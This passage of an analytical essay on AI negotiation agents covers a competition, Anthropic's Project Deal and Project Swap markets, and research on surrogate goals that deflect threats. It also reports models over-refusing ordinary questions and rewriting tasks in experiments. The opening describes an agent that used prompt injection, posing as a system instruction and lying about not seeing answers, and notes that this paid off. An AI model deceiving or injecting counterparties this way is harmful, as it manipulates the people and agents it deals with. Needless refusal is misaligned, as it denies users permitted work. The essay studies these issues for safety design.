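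It also shows that trickery can work. An agent called "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection. It sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their opening, middle and final offers, and falsely assured them that it wouldn't see the answers. It was among the best agents at claiming value. It ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for opponents' satisfaction, but each negotiation was a separate one-off, so their resentment couldn't hurt it later. An honest agent gives up gains of this kind. The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation instead. Before each negotiation, it worked out its own priorities, the other side's likely priorities and the point at which it would walk away.

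The competition's most important limitation is that ruthless agents failed because their opponents could leave. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay at the table even if it is treated badly. A threat creates this situation by making it worse to leave. A café that would otherwise walk away from a bullying bakery may stay and pay if it expects false reviews for refusing. We can therefore learn little from the competition about how well ruthless agents do when they can punish the other side for leaving.

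### Anthropic's two markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with 100 dollars to spend. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and how their agent should behave, and the agents then negotiated without further human help. In the version that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars.

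Some employees asked their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted them to be nice to colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, which wasn't significant either.

Which model negotiated made a clearer difference. In two of the four versions of the market, Anthropic secretly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 at random. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku. The median price was $12. People with Haiku didn't seem to notice the disadvantage, and rated their deals just as fair as people with Opus did.

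These results don't rule out an effect of aggression. The p-value for aggressive buyers was 0.778, which implies a margin of error of nearly 4 dollars in either direction. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers about 3.30 dollars an item, more than the better model did, or cost them about 4.50. Employees also chose their own instructions, whereas they were assigned a model at random.

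A second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), controlled the agents' instructions. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books after a short chat about what each person liked to read. The company then re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. Clubic reports that 201 employees took part. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to help make sure everyone went home with a book.

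The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones, but the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher. By comparison, agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those running on Haiku. The scores were based on Claude's ranking of the books for each person. After the chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A gain of 0.02 may therefore have done little to get people books they wanted to read.

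If the pattern holds elsewhere, a developer should worry more about making a model less capable than about making it less ruthless. A method that removes coercive skill but weakens general negotiating skill could hurt users more than a rule against threats would. The gap between models also matters for the argument that coercive gains cancel out, which holds only if the two sides are well matched.

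But neither market shows how much an agent can gain by making threats. The participants were colleagues trading used goods and books, and Anthropic notes that it didn't make the first market especially competitive or adversarial. Every agent was also a Claude model, which may have been unwilling to threaten anyone even when told to be ruthless. In that case, the 0.02 points measure the difference between two kinds of agent that both refrain from coercion. The gain from a threat also depends on how much the target can lose. Nobody in these markets stood to lose a business, so the results can't be extrapolated to a supply contract or a takeover.

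### What to do about other agents' threats

An agent that never threatens anyone will still receive threats. It can give in, refuse, or use a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what its user cares about. Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to build them into language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026).

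In one example, Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend 100 dollars on hostile advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could instruct his agent in advance to care as much about Alice burning 100 dollars of her own money as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This would cost her the same, and Bob's agent is just as likely to give in. But if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

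To compare the responses, suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob 300 dollars and earn Alice 300, and that the advertising would cost Bob 500. Suppose also that Alice always carries out a threat if the agent refuses.

| What Bob's agent does | Bob's average loss | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives in | $300 | $300 |
| Always refuses, and Alice knows this and makes no threat | $0 | $0 |
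| Always refuses, but Alice threatens anyway | $500 | −$100 |
| Gives in 60 per cent of the time | $380 | $140 |
| Gives in 60 per cent of the time, with a surrogate goal | $180 | $140 |

Giving in avoids the worst outcome of a single threat, which is all the table covers, but it makes Bob a profitable target. Always refusing is best if Alice believes he will refuse. If a fraction r of Bob's rivals know about his policy and therefore leave him alone, while the rest threaten him anyway, refusing costs him an average of 500 × (1 − r) dollars per rival. Giving in to all of them costs 300 dollars per rival, so refusing is better only if r is above 40 per cent.

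Refusal can also break off talks that might have led to agreement. Most scheduling negotiations in which other agents tried to coerce Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended in agreement. An agent that mistakes final offers or lawful fines for threats will refuse those too.

A surrogate goal leaves Alice as well off as before, so she has no reason to oppose it. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong his bargaining position is, which he would have to do if he offered to pay Alice to leave him alone. But the surrogate goal only removes the damage done when a threat fails. It doesn't stop the coercion, and Alice still drives Bob out of the market 60 per cent of the time.

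Bob can combine the two approaches. If his agent gives in only 20 per cent of the time, Alice loses an average of 20 dollars by threatening him (0.2 × 300 − 0.8 × 100 = −20). If she threatens him anyway, Bob loses an average of 60 dollars with the surrogate goal and 460 without it.

This works only if Alice chooses the surrogate threat. If both threats take the same resources and are equally likely to succeed, she has no reason to prefer either. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original kind of threat. But this also changes how the agent treats someone who has never heard of the surrogate goal.

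Alice must also believe that the agent really cares about burned money. Bob has an obvious reason to announce this goal and privately tell his agent to ignore it. It may also be hard to make the surrogate threat as costly for Alice as the original. Hostile advertising could expose her to a lawsuit, while burning her own money might not, so threatening to burn the same number of dollars could be safer for her and encourage her to make more threats.

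### Building a surrogate goal into a language model

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company threatens instead to burn the amount of money that spreading the rumours would have cost. They estimated how often a model gave in to each version by asking it 20 times. They wanted the model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

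They tried four methods:

1. Explain surrogate goals in the prompt and tell the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tune the model to respond to surrogate threats as it responds to ordinary ones.
3. Split the job into three separate prompts. The first asks whether the message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the second rewrites it as the ordinary threat that the sender would otherwise have made. The third asks for a response to the rewritten message without mentioning surrogate goals.
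4. Use the same three steps, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The third and fourth methods use separate prompts, which keep the model from reasoning that burned money can't hurt its user and refusing more often as a result. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model responds to exactly the message it would have seen without a surrogate goal.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step method close behind. The simple prompt did much worse and also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, which the other methods barely did.

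The researchers then tested for side effects. An agent with this surrogate goal should not, for example, start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes as a protest. The researchers used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, and estimated how much each method changed the model's choices.

| Method | Approximate change in the chance of acting to save the money |
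|---|---|
| Three steps | 1 to 5 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall, because it leaves a message unchanged unless it detects a surrogate threat. Both it and fine-tuning had at most a very small effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, maths and coding. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of these tests, mainly because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores stayed about the same with that prompt, but it refused far more often to say whether it agreed with various statements.

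The experiment used older models, and they could only give in or refuse. A real agent might call the police or run advertisements of its own, and it isn't obvious what the matching response to burned money would be. The experiment also didn't test the threatening side, so we don't know whether an agent in Alice's position would understand the surrogate goal, believe in it and switch to the harmless threat.

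### Does resisting threats take the same skill as making them?

Resisting threats takes some of the same skills as making them. To resist a threat, an agent has to recognise it, even in disguise. It also helps to judge whether the sender will carry it out by working out what the sender would gain or lose by doing so, much as a blackmailer weighs what the victim stands to gain or lose.

But the defender needs less information. A blackmailer has to uncover the café's vulnerabilities, while the café's agent can ask the owner about them, and an agent that always refuses doesn't need to know them at all. This suggests that a developer could weaken an agent's ability to find other people's vulnerabilities without making the agent much easier to intimidate.

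Besides recognising the form of a threat, an agent needs some understanding of harm to tell real threats from pointless ones. Each of the 101 scenarios also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend 100 dollars on baking pineapple pizzas. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless and real threats at the same rate, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions against giving in to pointless ones. The models seem to have responded to the pattern "do this or I will do that" whether or not "that" would hurt anyone. Filtering an agent's training text might weaken its understanding of harm.

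The three-step method relies even more on the coercive skill, because its second step requires the model to write a threat. GPT-3.5 often refused, and the researchers got usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. They don't explain the refusals, but a model trained to avoid harmful text might well refuse to write a threat, even to protect its user. A developer could give the rewriting to a separate model that never sends messages to the other side. The negotiating agent could then keep refusing to write threats, but the developer would still need a model that can write them.
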